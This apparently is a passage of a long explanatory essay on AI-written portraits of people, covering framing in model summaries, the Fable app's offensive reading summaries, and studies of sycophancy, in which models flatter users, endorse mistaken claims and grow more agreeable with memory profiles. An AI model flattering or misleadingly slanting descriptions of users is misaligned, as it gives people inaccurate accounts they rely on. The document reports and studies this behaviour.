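Some individual errors were unflattering. One participant wrote that she lived as if she were "embarrassed to exist", and the model rated her wish to avoid being shamed at 6, with a stated confidence of 95 per cent. She had rated it at 3, because she doesn't care much what other people think. Another participant enjoyed provoking interesting reactions from the chatbot, and the model rated his desire for power over people at 5 when he had given it a 2. It also gave a meditator a 2 for concern about nature, which he cares about deeply and had rated at 6. Overall, there is some sign that the model leans towards attractive values, but in this study the pattern could also come from gaps in what people talked about.

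### The trouble with self-reports

The questionnaires that all these comparisons treat as the right answer are often inaccurate. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* lists the usual problems: people give answers that make them look good, get tired, and have to describe themselves in general when their behaviour depends on the situation. In the values study, one participant realised that she had misread some questions about leadership. Another thought that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that the model's bolder answers might suit her better. A doctoral student admitted that his wish to be rich probably showed more in his chats than in his questionnaire. In such cases, the model could be more accurate than the questionnaire it disagrees with.

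Inconsistent answers also limit how well any judge can score. Participants' answers to the three questions about freedom of thought had a reliability of only 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement. By a standard formula, even a judge who knew exactly how much each participant valued freedom of thought could expect a correlation of no more than √0.18, or about 0.42, with those answers.

Longer personality questionnaires are much more consistent, so measurement error explains less of why the music results are weak. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, correcting for its errors raises a correlation of 0.30 to 0.30/√0.8, or about 0.34. The chance of placing someone in the correct half of the population then rises from about 60 to 61 per cent.

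## How a true summary can still mislead

A model can stick to the record, make no guesses about anyone's character, and still mislead a reader through *framing*, which is how a summary selects, emphasizes and words its facts and what it compares them with. Framing is harder to catch than an error, which someone can show to be false, because framing consists of choices about which true sentences to write and how to write them.

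*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares two summaries of a news article about a study, which had found that shops in South Africa were selling donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The human-written summary reported the finding and credited the study. A model's summary said the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both summaries can fit the facts, but only the second includes a judgment of how serious they are.

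### Six parts of a frame

Take again the reader whose 240 books include 96 crime novels, and suppose the model also knows which books were for a child and which classics went unfinished. Six kinds of choice then affect how a true portrait comes across:

| Part of the frame | One true sentence | Another true sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | "You read 96 crime novels." | "You read 12 books of poetry." |
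| Emphasis | "You read crime, and also history." | "You read history, and also crime." |
| Wording | "You gave up on 12 classics." | "You finished 12 classics and tried 12 more." |
| Standard of comparison | "Poetry is only a twentieth of your reading." | "You read more poetry than most adults." |
| Storyline | "You began with a thriller and have arrived at poetry." | "The first book you logged was a thriller and the latest is a book of poems." |
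| Tone | "Ninety-six crime novels. Should your family be worried?" | "You have read 96 crime novels." |

In a real portrait, several of these work at once. Here are three portraits of the same reader, all of them true:

> You have started a crime novel every five or six weeks for ten years. Crime accounts for 96 entries on your list, twice as many as any other kind of book. You also started 24 classics and gave up on half.

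> You read poetry, which most adults don't. You've added about one new collection a year to your list, which also includes 48 works of history and a dozen classics that you read to the end.

> Your list starts with a thriller and ends with a book of poems. The books in between include 36 fantasy novels read aloud to your child and 24 books of advice on how to live.

The first portrait suggests a reader who wants murder stories and has little patience for anything harder. It creates this impression mostly by leaving out the histories and the poetry, and partly through the words "gave up".

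The second summary could describe a cultivated person who has never opened a thriller. It also depends on selection, but the poetry looks important because of the standard of comparison. Twelve poetry books are few compared with the other 228 books on the list, but many compared with what most adults read.

The third portrait is a story about growing up, based almost entirely on the first and last entries. A random shuffle of this list would begin and end with different kinds of book about 76 per cent of the time, and a summary could turn nearly any such pair into a story. For example, if the list ran from poems to a thriller, the summary could describe a person who had stopped trying to impress anyone.

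Someone checking these portraits against the list would find no errors in any of the three. A reader who received only one would have no reason to suspect the other two were possible.

### The Fable case

The best-known dispute over a model-written portrait of readers was about framing. In December 2024, Fable, an app for tracking books and joining online book clubs, used OpenAI's software to write year-end summaries of users' reading, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 882*. In a New York Times report that The Star reprinted, Chris Gallello, the company's head of product, described the aim as a "fun sentence or two" based on the books' descriptions. The company also wanted the summaries to "playfully roast your taste", it said in a reply quoted in Smart Bitches, Trashy Books' *Fable’s Reader Summary Features Racism (And Probably AI)* (2025).

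Tiana Trammell, a Black reader in Detroit, joined in October and had no complaint about her earlier summaries. One described her bookshelf as "a quest for joy, justice, and the power of personal journeys", and she told reporters it made her feel seen. The one she opened on 29 December labelled her a "Soulful Explorer" whose journey "dives deep into the heart of Black narratives", leaving "mainstream stories gasping for air". It ended with "Don't forget to surface for the occasional white author, okay?"

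Fable's AI labelled the writer Danny B. Groves, who is Black and gay, a "Diversity Devotee". His summary included praise for a "vibrant kaleidoscope of voices and experiences" and a question about whether he was "ever in the mood for a straight, cis white man's perspective". USA Today's *Fable embroiled in controversy over offensive AI reader summaries. What happened?* (2025) mentions other examples, including one in which a user's books about disability "could earn an eye-roll from a sloth".

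Fable's position changed almost daily:

- On 31 December it replied to Trammell's post, agreed that the summary was "not ok" and passed it to the team.
- On 1 January it apologised and wrote that summaries should never refer to race, sexuality, religion, nationality or other protected classes.
- On 2 January it explained that an AI model produced the summaries for about two million users, and promised new guardrails. In a video the same day, Gallello announced an AI label, an opt-out, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and the removal of the "playfulness", as The Daily Dot's *‘What the actual what?’* reports.
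- On 3 January it decided to remove every feature that used AI, including the summaries and the year-end wraps.

Trammell had deactivated her account after the first video. Groves stayed for the book clubs but planned to favour other apps. The e-book subscription service Everand bought Fable that June, when Fable had three million users, according to Publishers Weekly's *Everand Acquires Online Book Club Platform Fable* (2025). According to its app store listing, Fable again offers monthly "Reading Wraps" and an annual wrap-up.

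Nobody outside the company knows how common such summaries were. Fable's head of community, Kimberly Marsh Allee, acknowledged two affected users, though others posted their own examples. Gallello called the summaries one of the app's most beloved features.

### The norm behind the joke

The offending lines are hard to fault on factual grounds. Trammell's ends with a request and Groves's with a question, neither of which can be false. The factual part, that both had read books by or about people outside the white majority, was probably right. A model judge checking whether each claim matched the reading list could have passed both summaries. Gallello said that Fable's filters for offensive language and topics had also failed. One likely reason is that neither line contains a slur.

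Both summaries are insulting because their jokes depend on an unstated assumption that the normal reader reads white authors. Divers surface because they can't live underwater, so "surface for the occasional white author" implies that reading Black authors is a temporary departure from the norm. "Mainstream stories" relies on the same assumption, and one reader quoted by The Daily Dot called the idea that Black stories aren't mainstream "truly bonkers".

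Groves showed the norm behind the sentence by reversing it. He told USA Today that nobody would ask someone who reads less varied books, "Are you ever in the mood for a gay, trans, Black woman's perspective?" A commenter at Smart Bitches, Trashy Books similarly asked whether men who read only white male authors got roasted for it.

Readers who mostly read white men may have got a nudge towards other authors. One of the site's contributors guessed that the software suggested the opposite of whatever a person read most, regardless of context. Fable doesn't appear to have published enough summaries for anyone to find out. Even if the same rule applied to everyone, it would have affected readers differently. Groves had spent years not reading because he couldn't find books that represented him, so a suggestion that he try the books he had always found everywhere was not a neutral recommendation.

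Trammell's objection was partly about evidence. She resented "the presumption that I do not read outside of my own race". Her screenshot showed 116 books for the year, and the summary appeared just after she had finished three by Black authors. If those three prompted the joke, it rested on less than 3 per cent of her reading. Fable hasn't explained how much of a user's history the model received.

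The rule that Fable announced on 1 January, never to mention race or sexuality, would have prevented both jokes. It would have kept Groves's summary from treating his reading as odd, but the summary would also have had to leave out his effort to read widely. He was proud of that effort, and it was the most deliberate part of his reading that year.

A summary can also reflect a norm without containing a rude sentence. Something like this might be one reason rap listeners at Deezer rated their portraits lower.

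### How often models change the frame

Pastorino and Moosavi measured framing in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They collected 15,499 summaries from 27 systems and had three GPT models vote on whether each was framed. A summary counted as framed if it presented the article through an identifiable interpretation, for example by assigning blame, using loaded words or leaving out something important.

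An expert in framing analysis labelled 320 of the summaries by hand, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases. Agreement with the three-model jury was substantial, with a kappa of 0.616. When the jury voted "framed", the experts agreed 77.8 per cent of the time. When it voted "not framed", the experts still found a frame in 16.3 per cent of cases. The researchers corrected for these errors by counting each summary as 0.778 or 0.163 of a framed one:

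framing rate = 0.778 × share voted framed + 0.163 × share voted not framed

If the jury votes "framed" on 60 of 100 summaries, the corrected rate is about 53 per cent, roughly the rate for human-written summaries of political news. Nearly all the more capable models, a group that includes GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, exceeded that human rate. For health and science, the human rate was 31 per cent, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. Small, older models often framed less than people did, but mostly because they wrote too badly to convey an interpretation.

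The comparison between models and people is less certain than the comparison between models, because the experts checked only model-written summaries. Applying the same correction to human-written summaries assumes that the jury makes the same mistakes on both, but a GPT jury might be better or worse at detecting a frame in prose that resembles its own.

Companies may be able to influence framing. Models given further training on the BBC summaries produced framed text 8 to 19 percentage points less often than the same models without it.

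Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, used a simpler measure of changes in framing. They had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and they counted the framing as changed if the two labels differed.

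| Model | Framing changed, reviews | Framing changed, interviews | Reviews moved from positive to neutral | Reviews moved from neutral to positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 21.2% | 1.6% |

Some of the differences between the labels for originals and summaries are probably noise. In a separate check, GPT-4o mini's labels matched reviewers' star ratings 92 per cent of the time. If it mislabelled 8 per cent of texts independently, the labels for an original and its summary would differ in about 2 × 0.08 × 0.92, or 15 per cent of cases, even if no summary had changed anything. Three of the four models had about that rate of differences on reviews. The real noise is probably lower, because a confusing review tends to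 produce a confusing summary, so the errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

The direction of the changes is better evidence. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of text, random labelling errors should move about as many reviews from neutral to positive as from positive to neutral. But moves from positive to neutral were about three times as common as the reverse for three of the models and 13 times as common for Phi-3 Mini, so the models do seem to have toned down praise.

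A summary that changes a review's sentiment label isn't always a distortion. In one example, a reviewer calls a tablet fun and useful, praises its apps and looks, complains about the storage and battery, and returns it. GPT-3.5's summary keeps a little of the praise and most of the complaints, and the label changes from neutral to negative. Someone deciding whether to buy the tablet might find the summary fairer than the label change implies.

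Alessa and colleagues also tried telling the models to be unbiased and to preserve the original sentiment. In summaries of reviews, this cut Phi-3 Mini's rate of changed framing from 34.5 to 25.5 per cent but raised Llama 3.2's from 14.9 to 24.0 per cent. None of the 18 remedies they tested fixed every problem, and some that broadened a summary's coverage made its sentiment less faithful. They did not test whether the altered summaries changed anyone's decisions.

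These two studies show that fluent summaries often shift the slant of their source, at least with the older models tested. They can't show how often portraits of people are slanted. Researchers can compare a summary with the central event of a news article or the sentiment of a review, but a list of 240 titles has neither, so any slant in the portrait comes from the model or the request. The direction of the slant may also differ, because praise in a portrait is about the person reading it rather than a product such as a tablet, and is itself a frame.

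### Storylines in summaries of people's lives

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on portraits. The study used interviews, averaging about 3,500 words, in which 154 Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. To protect the participants' privacy, the team used only models that could run on secure hardware, choosing three small ones from the Llama and Qwen families. Each model wrote five summaries of every interview, with a list of the person's core values.

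The values the models listed most often were resilience, family and personal growth. Three psychology researchers who read eight of the interviews in full repeatedly noticed that the summaries omitted painful events or passed over them quickly. The summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. Another summary mentioned the murder of a participant's father matter-of-factly. One woman had talked at length about sexual abuse in childhood, but her summary didn't mention it. The paper suggests this omission may be a side effect of safety training.

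Omission can also make a summary false. One man described early success at school and then a slide into addiction connected with his family. A summary left out the school years and falsely stated that his whole life had revolved around addiction.

The emphasis on growth may have at least two other sources. People who describe their lives as a book may tell stories of growth themselves, and Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that their counts of values mix what participants said with what the models added. The prompt also asked how the person finds meaning in life, which invites an uplifting answer.

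The team added one sentence to the prompt giving the participant's race and gender and left the interview unchanged, so any difference in the output has to come from the model. With this sentence, all three models listed self-awareness or growth less often for Black men. Llama 3.1 listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Many of the shifts were small, and the team acknowledges that some of these models may still be good enough for practical use.

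A model could easily present a reading list of 24 self-help books as a journey of personal growth. The list might equally belong to someone who tried 24 solutions to one problem and found that none worked.

### How the question sets the frame

The person or company asking for a portrait also chooses much of its framing. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested how far instructions can shift a summary's political slant. Nine models each summarised the same 1,000 news articles four times, with instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the slant of every summary.

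When instructed to lean left, Grok 4 produced summaries that were labelled "left" 95 per cent of the time, and when instructed to lean right, it produced ones labelled "right" 83 per cent of the time. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 85 and 61 per cent. Some smaller models barely responded to the instructions. Qwen 3's figures were 12 and 7 per cent, and most of its failures were labelled centrist. So models can slant summaries of the same article in opposite directions on request, but how often they succeed varies by model.

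The results for the "faithful" instruction are harder to interpret. Even the best model's summaries matched the original article's label only 44 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. The summaries may have drifted towards the centre. But Gemini also labelled the full articles poorly, so the slant may have been too faint for it to detect in either version.

Requests for portraits contain assumptions in the same way. Here are three that someone might send with the list of 240 books:

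| Request | What it takes for granted | A possible reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "List the genres." | The books fall into genres. | "Crime 96, history 48, fantasy 36, self-help 24, classics 24, poetry 12." |
| "What does this say about me?" | The books reveal the reader's character. | "You like to see disorder explained and put right." |
| "Roast me." | Something on the list deserves mockery. | "Twenty-four self-help books, and you still abandoned half the classics." |

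The first reply is the least open to slant, although it lists crime first and doesn't mention that a child chose the fantasy. The model can hardly answer the second request with "not much". To write a roast, it has to find a standard that the reader falls short of, and if the list doesn't suggest one, it has to look elsewhere. It can use the unfinished classics for the 240 books, but for Trammell's list it apparently used the authors' race.

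Someone who types "roast me" has chosen that frame and can discount the result, but Fable's users hadn't asked to be roasted. After the complaints, the company kept the data but changed the model's task. Landymore's *Book App Alarmed as Its AI Starts Mocking Users for Reading Books* reports that Marsh Allee told Wired the company had removed the part that roasted the reader, so that the model "simply summarizes the user's taste in books".

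*DeFrame* (2026) finds that phrasing a question positively or negatively substantially changes how biased a model's answers appear. Asking "What do I care about?" instead of "What do I avoid?" could produce quite a different portrait from the same list, and a user might accept either one as a description of themselves.

A summary's framing can also influence another model that reads it, as happens with a memory profile. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), the framing of news headlines changed how misleading and severe four Chinese models judged them to be. Giving the models the full article reduced the bias in their severity ratings by 54 to 80 per cent. A chatbot that can look up the original conversations may therefore be less swayed by a slanted note about its user, though probably not immune.

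### Whether a neutral summary is possible

Someone could object that this argument applies to every summary, and that if no neutral summary exists, calling a portrait framed is no criticism of it. Any portrait shorter than the list leaves books out, and whatever it mentions first gets more attention. About half of the BBC's human-written summaries of political news were framed.

Framing can also make a portrait worth reading. A complete list of 240 titles has very little slant, but the user already has that list. The portrait that begins with poetry highlights a habit that looks trivial in the totals, and the user may be glad to see it recognized.

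The objection is right that neutrality is the wrong goal. Asking for balance doesn't avoid the problem, since "centrist" was one of the four slants Kennedy and colleagues requested. But that doesn't make all frames equally good. The experts in *Frame In, Frame Out* usually agreed with the jury about which news summaries added an interpretation, and "hit by a growing scandal" plainly adds more interpretation than a list of the animals involved. Portraits can still be held to two weaker standards.

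One remedy is to disclose the frame. Psychologists who interpret interviews often publish a statement of how their own background may have affected what they saw. A model has no such background, so Subbiah and colleagues propose a "positionality portrait", a chart of how a model tends to shift the stories of different groups. For a single reading list, one sentence might be enough: "This covers your three largest genres and compares them only with each other." The AI label that Fable planned would not have met this standard, because it would have disclosed to Trammell that AI wrote the joke but not which reader the model was comparing her with.

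It helps when a summary states proportions. *REFER* (2025) notes that models summarising many people's opinions often fail to represent the full range, and proposes prompting them to reason in frequencies. In a portrait, "12 of your 240 books are poetry" lets the reader judge how much weight a paragraph about poetry deserves.

The other standard is whether a conclusion still holds when the frame changes. "You read more crime than anything else" is true with or without the child's books and the abandoned classics. "You read a lot of poetry" is true compared with most adults but not compared with the rest of the list, so an honest portrait would have to name the comparison. "You have moved from thrillers to poetry" stops being true as soon as the reader logs another thriller.

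Groves applied the same test when he reversed the sentence about white men. Fable could have run it before releasing the feature by inventing 1,000 readers, giving half of them mostly Black authors and the other half mostly white ones, and counting how often each group's summaries included advice to read somebody else.

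## Flattery, and how personal data increases it

Fable's year-end jokes misjudged people by insulting them, but a portrait can also misjudge people through praise, which fewer readers will complain about. Researchers who study chatbots usually call this *sycophancy*, or agreeing with users or praising them more than the facts warrant.

### Agreement, viewpoint and self-image

The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a mistake. If a user says that Camus published *The Outsider* in 1962, a sycophantic model agrees, or gives the right year, 1942, but backs down when the user asks "Are you sure?"

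A model can also adopt a person's viewpoint without openly agreeing with them. Jain, Park and colleagues call this perspective sycophancy in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). Their example is a model that describes a news article from a liberal or conservative angle to suit the reader. A model writing a portrait could do the same by telling a socialist that their 48 histories are really about class.

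Portraits are probably most prone to sycophancy that protects a person's self-image. The sociologist Erving Goffman used *face* to mean the image a person tries to maintain in front of others. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie et al., 2025) applies the idea to chatbots, which can protect a user's face by affirming their choices or by not correcting them. Jain and colleagues use the term *agreement sycophancy* for both this behavior and agreeing with the user.

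Du and colleagues also point out that flattery doesn't need false statements. It can exaggerate something true or leave out faults, so a check against the reading list may not catch it, as with Fable's jokes.

Praise isn't sycophancy when the facts support it. If a log shows that someone finished all seven volumes of Proust, "You finished one of the longest novels ever written" is accurate praise. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) define agreement as sycophantic only when a claim, preference or self-assessment calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Their grading software labels how well the facts support each claim before it evaluates the model's reply, and it also counts strong pushback against a valid claim as an error. Sympathy alone doesn't count against a reply, since a model can say that a diagnosis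 sounds frightening without endorsing the user's theory about it.

### What flattery looks like in a portrait

The list of 240 books gives a model plenty of material for flattery, even if it invents nothing:

| What the list shows | Flattering sentence | How it flatters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 of 24 classics unfinished | "You know your own mind and never read out of duty." | Turns a neutral fact into a virtue |
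| 24 self-help books | "You are committed to growing as a person." | Turns a neutral fact into a virtue |
| 96 crime novels, 48 histories, 12 books of poetry | "History and poetry run through your reading." | Leaves out the most ordinary item |
| Six kinds of book in ten years | "Few people read as widely as you do." | Calls a common habit rare |

The reader may have dropped the classics out of boredom. The claim about reading widely needs a comparison with other readers, which the list can't provide.

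Jain and colleagues include two real portraits that show the same tendency. They asked GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to guess each participant's personality from two weeks of chats, especially how the person handles conflict. One participant had apparently asked mostly about data analysis, lab results and the wording of emails. One model's portrait describes this person as "thoughtful, detail-oriented, and someone who values clarity and thoroughness". The other's describes them as methodical, diplomatic and considerate, citing the care they took over the tone of their emails.

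Neither portrait contains an unfavourable trait, although a person who checks the tone of their emails may be anxious about what colleagues think, and one who often asks for input before deciding may be indecisive. The chats aren't enough to tell which reading is right, and both models gave the kinder one throughout. Two examples from a survey appendix can't show how common this is.

The appendix also shows that a model can decline to guess. When the researchers asked about politics, one model described the user as a pragmatic, evidence-minded moderate based on a similar set of technical questions, while the other replied that it had no basis for an inference.

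### Advice for 38 students

The best evidence that personal data increases sycophancy comes from research on advice. Jain and colleagues recruited 38 American college students, who used the study's chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts and varied what else they gave the models.

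The ten conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers decide who was at fault. The forum had blamed the person asking in every case. In one, a traveller with a European visa leaves the airport for a free hotel room after a cancelled flight, while a friend without a visa spends 17 hours in a noisy terminal with no seats. A reply counted as sycophantic if GPT-4o judged that it did not suggest the person asking had done anything wrong.

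Some prompts contained only the conflict. Others added unrelated chats, the student's own chats, or a memory profile of up to 20 sentences that a model had written from the student's chats. The model was told to include the user's key personality information, so the profile was a short portrait.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with unrelated chats | Change with own chats | Change with memory profile |
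| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1* | +2* | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6* |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5* | +3* |

*Not statistically significant.*

The changes are in percentage points, although they appear in the paper in the form "+45%". A relative increase of 45 per cent would take Gemini from 30 to about 44 per cent, but the paper's regression gives about 75 per cent. The 45-point estimate is for students who were neither men nor liberals. Weighting the estimates by the actual mix of students gives about 42 points, so the distinction hardly matters here.

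GPT 5.1 is the main exception. Neither the student's chats nor the memory profile significantly changed how often it let the user off, and unrelated chats made it do so less often. A second version of the analysis, which combined all the types of context, found a small but significant increase of about 6 percentage points with memory profiles. GPT 5.1's results are still much better than Gemini's, although it let the user off in 41 per cent of replies even without added context.

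In Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, the profile raised sycophancy far more than the full chats did. The chats contained everything a model had used to write the profile, so the amount of personal information doesn't explain the difference. The profile also came with an instruction to use the person's traits in the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information. In Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, the two models they could check, they detected no link between sycophancy and how accurately the model had guessed the student's personality.

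Unlike approving of someone, mirroring their views requires information about their opinions. The students rated how closely short explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving the model their chats made no significant difference on average, but the match improved when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. On a four-point scale, ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when the model had guessed a student's views very accurately than when it made no guess.

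The baseline rates are less reliable than the changes between conditions. The researchers used ChatGPT to shorten each Reddit post to 100 words or fewer and remove personal details, which may have cut whatever put the person in the wrong. In one shortened version, someone who keeps finding a friend's hair in their food suggests a hairnet, and many people wouldn't blame them. But the same ten conflicts appeared in every condition, so the comparisons are much less affected. The judge matched the majority of human annotators in 81.5 per cent of cases, while the annotators agreed with each other in about 75 per cent.

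### A one-paragraph profile and 14 models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger and more tightly controlled test. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, with each message designed to get a model to endorse a doubtful claim. In one, a student with three days left has built a college application essay around an unsupported statistic and asks whether the approach is on the right track.

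Fourteen models answered these messages with and without personal context. When a one-paragraph description of the person came directly before the message, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points, from about 22 to 29 per cent. A description of someone chosen to be dissimilar changed the rate by only 0.35 points. A long run of unrelated maths, science and coding questions lowered it by 1.45 points, so extra text alone can't explain the increase.

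A matching profile mattered in the Meta team's test, but Jain and colleagues found that a model's understanding of the user made no difference, probably because the two teams used different kinds of questions. Jain and colleagues used generic conflicts that any student might have, whereas the Meta team wrote each message to fit its invented author. A portrait is closer to the Meta test, because the request is about the person the data describes.

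The average also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Inappropriate agreement, no profile | With matching profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 41% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 50% |

All 14 models showed an increase, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's was only about 2 points here, compared with 45 in the advice study. The size of the effect depends on the test as well as the model, so neither figure is a safe estimate for portraits.

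The results for self-assessments are the most relevant to portraits. Models inappropriately agreed with 29.8 per cent of doubtful claims that people made about themselves, compared with 16.6 per cent of factual claims. A matching profile raised these rates by similar amounts, 6.02 percentage points for self-assessments and 5.15 for factual claims.

This rate doesn't measure undeserved praise. The category includes people who think too little of themselves and people whose beliefs have lost touch with reality. In one of the study's examples, a user whom five doctors have declared healthy concludes that the doctors are incompetent or hiding something. A model that agreed would be sycophantic without flattering the user.

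The way a person wrote affected inappropriate agreement more than the profile did. With no added context, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages whose writers seemed closed to criticism, and with 14.0 per cent of messages that invited it. If the same holds for portraits, the wording of the request could affect flattery more than the personal data does.

The grading software matched the human majority on 92 per cent of 299 examples. In all 24 disagreements, the software found inappropriate agreement where people had not, so the true rates may be a little lower. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also expect smaller effects with real users, whose preferences are less obvious than those of invented people. Their method requires checkable claims, so they exclude questions of taste, the subject of most portraits of readers and listeners.

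### Where the habit comes from

The usual explanation for flattery is that people prefer replies that agree with them, and models trained on human preferences learn to agree. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, whose earlier work Bhattacharjee and colleagues review, found that users tend to prefer replies that match their beliefs. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models also become more agreeable over time because developers increasingly train them on text from earlier conversations between people and models. The preference data gives this theory only limited support.

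In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 because the update had made the model too sycophantic. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. The episode is good evidence that training choices can make a widely used product more sycophantic, but it doesn't establish that people generally choose flattery when they compare two replies.

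Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for that preference in three datasets of human choices between replies. For each one they calculated:

gap = share of choices where the preferred reply was more validating − share where it was less validating

In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, the preferred reply was more validating than the rejected one 35.5 per cent of the time and less validating 24.9 per cent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for votes on the website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points for Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of the preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. Inappropriate agreement was more common in preferred replies than in rejected ones by only 2.3 points in the Anthropic dataset, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

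When people in Community Alignment made unsupported claims about themselves, annotators leaned towards the less validating reply by 7.7 points. The other two datasets had too few such cases to report. These cases are the closest thing to portraits in the preference data, and the result counts against the idea that people always reward flattery. But most of these choices concern single claims in ordinary conversations, and people may judge a whole description of their character less strictly.

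A weak preference could still matter if training amplifies it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a related possibility with model judges. They asked a version of Claude to write grading criteria for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". They then trained some copies of a small Llama model using these criteria, and others using criteria that favoured the opposite of each quality.

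After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent in models trained towards the qualities and 36.9 per cent in those trained away from them. The model trained towards the quality agreed more in all 20 pairs, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. But the researchers had chosen these qualities because they were likely to encourage agreement, and 20 randomly chosen qualities had mixed effects. The experiment therefore shows one way sycophancy can enter a model, but not how often it does.

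Companies that produce portraits could run into the same problem. Spotify used model judges to grade its listening reports for tone as well as accuracy. If a judge's criteria reward warmth and the company trains a model on high-scoring reports, the model could learn to praise listeners without anyone asking for praise. Nobody appears to have tested this on portraits.

### What memory software keeps

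Memory software can make a trained model more sycophantic. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested six models with and without four kinds of memory software, using long conversation histories from 20 people. Of the benchmark's 1,700 items, 400 test sycophancy, and the rest test whether a model brings up irrelevant personal details or repeats itself.

On the sycophancy items, a score of 100 means the model fully resisted. On questions containing factual errors, GPT-4o Mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it, depending on the memory system. On moral and social dilemmas, its score fell from 83 to between 43 and 51. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62 on factual errors. These questions invite agreement with a mistake or a one-sided opinion, so they don't measure how a model describes someone.

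Hu and colleagues also examined the models' attention, the internal weighting that affects how much each piece of text influences the reply. After adjusting for length, they found that models gave stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. That may help explain the lower scores, though attention weights alone don't prove what caused a reply.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found a more specific cause. They simulated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, and later asked a model a question that the belief would lead it to answer incorrectly. They counted how often the model gave the user's wrong answer to questions it had answered correctly without any context.

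For GPT-5.2 on moral questions, this happened 5.7 per cent of the time when the model had the full earlier conversation, and 41.2 per cent of the time when it had notes from the memory system Mem0. With two other systems, MemOS and Zep, the rates were 34.3 and 18.1 per cent. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where the rate rose from 1.1 per cent to between 2.6 and 3.7 per cent. Some of the moral results may occur because models treat a note about the user's values as a guide to the answer the user wants.

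Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 very short notes from each moral conversation, and these mostly recorded what the user had said and left out the chatbot's objections. Its sycophancy rate was 43.7 per cent when the chatbot had supported the user's mistake and 42.1 per cent when the chatbot had criticised it. Zep's rate fell from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent between the same two conditions, which suggests that it kept more of the criticism. When the user had admitted the error, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9 per cent.

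A portrait could flatter a user without the model inventing any praise, if the memory system stores the user's opinion of themselves but not the chatbot's objection to it. Suppose a user says, "I'm an excellent judge of character," and the chatbot points out that they have just described three business partners who cheated them. The memory system stores only "User is an excellent judge of character". A year later, the user asks for a portrait and reads that they have a gift for understanding people.

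Some items in the benchmark *PersistBench* (2026) test whether a model flatters or affirms the self-image implied by a stored profile. These cases are close to flattery in a portrait, but the questions are about other subjects, and the model should answer them without being swayed by the profile, whereas a portrait is supposed to use it.

### How much of this applies to portraits

No published study seems to have directly measured how much models flatter people when describing them from their own data. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026) comes nearest, with a study of 20 people at one organisation. OpenAI's o1 model read their workplace messages and meeting transcripts, collected examples of how each person communicated, and filled in a standard questionnaire about them. The participants filled in the same questionnaire about themselves.

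The model consistently rated people higher on socially desirable traits than they had rated themselves. It did so even though the researchers had told it to act as an objective observer and it was producing ratings with short reasons rather than a message to the person. This suggests that models may lean towards favourable descriptions even when they aren't addressing anyone.

There are other explanations. People are usually on their best behaviour in meetings, so the transcripts may really have shown them as more considerate than they feel. Some participants may have rated themselves too modestly. Shang and colleagues don't treat the self-ratings as correct, and several participants reconsidered their own ratings after seeing the model's evidence.

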